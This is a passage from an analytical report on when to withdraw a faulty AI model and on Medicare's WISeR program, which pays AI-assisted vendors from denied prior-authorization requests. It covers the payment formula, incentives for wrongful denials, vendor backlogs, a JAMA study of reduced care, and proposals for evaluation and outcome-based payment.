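If a departure costs $1,500, the clinic should withdraw the new assistant once it thinks the loss is at least 44% likely, well short of conventional proof. If a departure costs less than the break-even price of about $667, the clinic should keep the assistant even if it is certain of the loss. The calculation leaves out the work of switching, which may take a few minutes for a setting or months for a canceled contract. Dangerous failures need a separate rule. If the assistant tells two patients with chest pain to wait until Monday, the clinic should withdraw it the same day and investigate afterward.

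Anthropic has reversed changes on incomplete evidence. In 2025, it confirmed one of the server bugs in Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. It rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 anyway, as a precaution. In April 2026, it withdrew the brevity instruction as soon as one evaluation showed a drop. But it kept the lower reasoning effort as the default for almost five weeks, although users began to complain soon after the release and the old default would have been easy to restore.

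An early reversal makes it harder to learn whether the change caused the problem, especially if the clinic reverses several changes together. If the suspected harm is minor, the clinic can keep a small random group of patients on the new version to find out. If the possible harm is serious, it should test the withdrawn version on stored messages, where a bad answer can't hurt anyone. The managers should write down the conditions for a reversal before the release, because once the savings are in the budget, they will have a reason to delay and wait for more data.

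## Medicare's WISeR program: AI vendors paid from averted spending

In Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program, companies review requests for treatment and earn money when Medicare doesn't pay for the treatment. Doctors and patients can't choose or remove these companies, whereas the clinic in the earlier examples chose its assistant and can withdraw it. CMS started the program on January 1, 2026, and plans to run it for six years.

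The vendors mainly handle prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the payer to approve coverage before a treatment and sends records showing that the patient qualifies. Private insurers require this for many services. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), traditional Medicare had required it only for a short list, including recurring ambulance rides. WISeR adds more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. They include epidural steroid injections (given near the spine for pain), implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

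### How the reviews work

Each state has one vendor. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. The vendors use AI to help compare each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules, which WISeR doesn't change. If the request meets the rules, the vendor issues an approval that lasts 120 days.

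CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), last updated in May 2026, says vendors should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the patient's condition.

The doctor can also skip prior authorization. Medicare's regional contractors, which normally process claims, then hold the bill while the vendor decides whether Medicare should pay it. By then the doctor has already treated the patient and risks not being paid.

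### What a denial is worth

The guide sets out the payment for each denied request in four steps, which amount to this formula:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare has recently paid for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of 2025 claims for the service in that state that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary. The discount keeps vendors from earning money on savings that Medicare was already making. The multiplier depends on the vendor's quality score.

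| Quality score | Quality multiplier |
|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% |
| 60–84% | 95% |
| Below 60% | 90% |

If the benchmark were $2,000 and the discount 10%, a vendor with a high quality score would earn $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $450 for a denial, and one with the lowest possible score would earn $405. When a vendor rejects a bill after treatment, CMS applies the same formula to the amount Medicare would have paid.

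Published reports disagree about the vendors' share. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put it at up to 20%, and CCAGW (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, gave 10–20%. This report uses the guide's figure of 25%, because CMS revised the payment method in December 2025, days before the launch, and the lower figures may describe earlier terms.

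A vendor spends money reviewing every request, but its only income from the program comes from denials. Medicare's regular contractors also review some claims before payment, but CMS pays them based on what the reviews cost, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings.

CMS's actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter opposes the program and quotes only that phrase, so the quotation doesn't show how large an effect the actuary expected or how much the safeguards would reduce it. EFF lists the actuary's estimates among the records that CMS has released.

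### CMS's case and its safeguards

CMS chose services with a record of suspected waste or fraud. The WISeR services cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes, according to figures from the research organization KFF cited by Financial Express. Average spending on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, an increase that patients' needs are unlikely to explain.

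Preventing unnecessary treatment can also protect patients. In its notice of the program, CMS (2025) cites a study that estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. CMS also hopes to speed up reviews. Some private insurers told the agency that their software approves requests almost instantly when the coverage rules are very clear.

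The best evidence in the notice comes from an earlier prior authorization program for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. CMS says the program contributed to a significant reduction in spending. An evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths, although reviewers had denied rides to some patients. These measures were suitable because many of the patients had kidney failure and could quickly end up in the hospital if they missed dialysis.

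That evidence supports prior authorization more than it supports WISeR's payment model, because the ambulance requests were reviewed by Medicare's regular contractors, who did not receive a share of the savings. The likely harms also differ. A patient who can't get an injection for back pain may suffer for months without going to the hospital.

CMS says the payment method discourages improper denials through several safeguards:

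- A licensed clinician must review every request before the vendor denies it.
- CMS audits vendors' decisions and scores their accuracy and timeliness.
- Doctors can resubmit a request any number of times. The vendor bears the cost of each review but can earn only one payment per patient for a service.
- A vendor earns nothing for a denial that a resubmission or appeal overturns, and CMS can take back money it has already paid.
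- CMS can require a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the program.

Vendors must also exempt from review any doctor who has submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. The first exemptions were due in July 2026.

### How strong the incentive is

Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, a post for EFF, points out that a low quality score reduces a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. The effect is easy to calculate if every denial pays the same. A vendor that issues 1,000 proper denials at $450 each earns $450,000. Suppose it adds wrongful denials, all of which stand, and its score falls to the lowest band. It then needs only 112 of them to come out ahead:

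1,112 × $405 = $450,360

The vendor needs 112 wrongful denials to make up for the lower score, whatever the price of a denial, because 1,000 ÷ 0.9 is about 1,111. If the score falls only to the middle band, it needs 53.

The bands can make the incentive stronger than this. A vendor whose score falls from 95% to 85% loses nothing, so every wrongful denial in that range earns the full $450. A vendor already below 60% can't lose any more through the multiplier. Real denials also differ in value. At the same discount, wrongly denying one $20,000 service pays as much as wrongly denying ten $2,000 services.

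The calculation leaves out most of CMS's safeguards. Resubmissions reduce the vendor's gain because it loses its payment and must pay for another review. If a second review costs $60 and always reverses a wrongful denial, the vendor still gains on average unless doctors contest more than 88% of its wrongful denials. If a second review costs $200, the threshold falls to 69%. Reviews of difficult cases that involve a call between two doctors could well cost that much.

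Corrective action and termination are probably stronger deterrents than the multiplier. A vendor that expects years of income from Medicare, and sells similar services to private insurers, has good reason not to risk its contract for a few hundred denials. But CMS has to detect the wrongful denials and be willing to act against its only vendor in a state.

The guide's payment rules also have gaps. A vendor may deny a request because of technical errors in the paperwork, and that denial can qualify for payment if the request includes basic details such as the patient's Medicare number. A later approval cancels the payment only if the doctor resubmitted within 120 days. If a doctor gives up after a denial in January and resubmits successfully in June, Medicare pays for the treatment, but the vendor appears to keep its share of the savings even though the denial only delayed the spending.

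The exemption rule has a similar weakness, because the vendor's own decisions determine which doctors reach the 90% threshold. A vendor that denies more requests keeps more doctors under review.

### What appeals reveal

Experience in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers have long used prior authorization, suggests that a low number of successful appeals doesn't show that a vendor's denials are sound. KFF found that these insurers denied about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

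Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals overturned about 9.6% of all denials. Nobody appealed 88% of denials, so the figures can't show how many of those were wrong. The high success rate doesn't apply to them, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win by supplying a missing document.

A random audit gives a better estimate. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Its 2022 report estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

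Appeals may reveal even less in WISeR. A doctor can appeal only a denied bill, not a denied request, and so must first treat the patient and submit a bill that Medicare will refuse. Resubmitting the request is easier, and doctors may do it more often than they appeal in Medicare Advantage. But if they contested only 11.7% of wrongful denials and won every time, a vendor would need to issue just 127 wrongful denials for 112 to stand.

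### Letters, backlogs and denials

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the program. Records released since then include letters CMS sent to four of the six vendors in the first three months. The table summarizes Hanson's account of the letters.

| Vendor | Problem CMS raised | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
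| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Cited a late start and technical problems, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension | No written reply in the release |

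One approval request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF, and doctors in Ohio described patients in tears from pain while they waited for a decision. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a Washington veteran with severe back pain who waited three weeks for a denial and four more for an approval.

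Much of this looks more like a rushed launch than a response to the payment formula. A month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which would have earned it nothing. A vendor also earns nothing from a request it leaves unanswered.

The number of denials is more relevant to the incentive. Two vendors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix denied more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* puts the approval rate in Washington at 47%. In Texas, officials estimated that Cohere approved 62% of requests on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care.

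These rates don't show how many denials were wrong. CMS selected the services because it suspected waste, so a careful reviewer might deny many requests. Some denials may also reflect missing documents. The rates for Washington and Texas aren't directly comparable, because one covers all decisions and the other only first attempts. CMS's doubts about Virtix are stronger evidence of a problem than the 47% rate. But Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

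### The fall in treatment

In a research letter published by JAMA in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the program's effect on how much care patients received. Their difference-in-differences analysis used records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics to compare the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before the launch (2024–2025) and after it (January to June 2026). HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarizes the results.

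| Service | Change in monthly visits due to the program | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other WISeR services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

If these figures are averages per state, the six states together had about 6,000 fewer visits in six months at the hospitals and clinics in the data. Given the comparison, the program probably caused most of the fall.

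Neprash said that the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It may also be too early to tell how much of that care was canceled rather than postponed. If every procedure took place four weeks later than before, about 15% of six months' procedures would move past the end of June, even if every patient eventually got one. Not every procedure was delayed that long, but the delays in Washington suggest that postponement could explain part of the fall. Monthly numbers should recover once the backlog stops growing if procedures were postponed, but they will stay low if vendors are preventing treatment or doctors have stopped asking for it.

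### Legal and funding status

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program.

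As of November 2026 the program was still running, under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. Its replacement could end WISeR, and Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027. CMS has said it may add more services and regions. According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 considered cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, for which a several-week delay could do much more harm.

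### How to find out whether patients lost needed care

CMS said in its notice that it would monitor effects on quality and outcomes, and it chose the six states partly so that evaluators could compare them with other states under the same claims contractors. EFF lists evaluation contracts among the released records. To find out whether the savings came from cutting waste, evaluators would have to examine individual decisions and what happened to the patients afterward.

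The first step is a blinded review, in which independent specialists would examine a random sample of approved and denied requests without knowing the vendor's decisions. With 400 denials from each vendor, they could estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points. At least two specialists should judge each request, since physicians often disagree. The sample should include approvals because a vendor that approves everything makes no wrongful denials but doesn't remove any waste.

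The reviewers should judge separately whether the request met Medicare's rules and whether the patient needed the treatment. A request with a missing scan report may not meet the rules even though the patient needed the treatment. To judge need, the reviewers would have to see the patient's full records, not just what the doctor sent to the vendor.

CMS could measure the effect of denials on health with a randomized trial. It would approve a small random share of the requests that vendors were about to deny, leaving out any that a clinician considered dangerous or fraudulent. The other denials would stand. Vendors shouldn't know in advance which decisions CMS will reverse, and CMS should pay them as if all the denials had stood, so that the trial gives them no reason to behave differently.

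Interviewers who don't know which group each patient is in would then ask patients about their pain and ability to walk, perhaps after three months and again after a year. Medicare's records could also show emergency visits, later surgery and opioid prescriptions. With 1,000 patients in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.3 points on a ten-point pain scale, if individual scores typically vary by about 2.5 points. Two vendors denied over 20,000 requests in three months, so finding enough patients should not be difficult.

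If the patients whose denials CMS reversed did no better than other denied patients, the vendors were probably removing waste. If they had clearly less pain, the program was causing quality loss. The trial would miss patients whose doctors no longer submit requests, so the evaluation should also compare all patients with the same conditions in WISeR states with those elsewhere.

Evaluators should measure delay separately, from the first request to the treatment or the final refusal. A vendor could answer every submission within three days and still leave a patient waiting for weeks if the doctor resubmits four times. Evaluators should include requests that are still open, since an average of answered requests leaves out the longest waits. They should also report the delay for the slowest tenth of requests alongside the median.

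They should also report results separately for each vendor and service, and for the patients most likely to lose care. Hospitals in Washington added staff to handle the paperwork, but a small rural practice may be unable to. If such practices resubmit less often, their patients will bear more of the wrongful denials, even if the vendor makes mistakes equally often for everyone. Before seeing the results, CMS should decide how many wrongful denials and how much delay it would accept.

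### Paying for outcomes instead

CMS has taken a different approach in its ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 and planned to start in July 2026. ACCESS pays organizations to treat chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, musculoskeletal pain and depression, with the help of technology. They earn the full amount only if enough patients reach health targets, such as lower blood pressure or less pain.

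An organization in ACCESS can still profit by spending less on each patient, but it risks losing income if the patients don't improve, whereas a WISeR vendor's payment doesn't depend on the patient's health. Outcome payments also have weaknesses. An organization can favor patients who are likely to improve, and people who join when their blood pressure is unusually high will often have a lower reading later without any treatment.

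CMS couldn't simply apply the same method to WISeR, because the vendors don't treat patients and have little influence over their recovery. It could instead pay a fixed fee for each review, whether the vendor approves or denies the request, and deduct money for errors that auditors find. The vendor would then have no direct financial reason to prefer a denial.

If CMS keeps paying for denials, the penalty for a wrongful one has to be large, because auditors see only a sample. Suppose they check 5% of denials at random and CMS takes back the payment for any they find to be wrong. A vendor that earns $450 per denial keeps the money 95% of the time, so the additional penalty has to be at least $8,550 to remove the expected gain:

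0.95 × $450 ÷ 0.05 = $8,550

CMS could also set a minimum accuracy rate and pay nothing to vendors that fall below it. Under a fixed fee, a vendor would spend the least by approving every request without reviewing it, so the penalties and the minimum rate would have to cover wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials.
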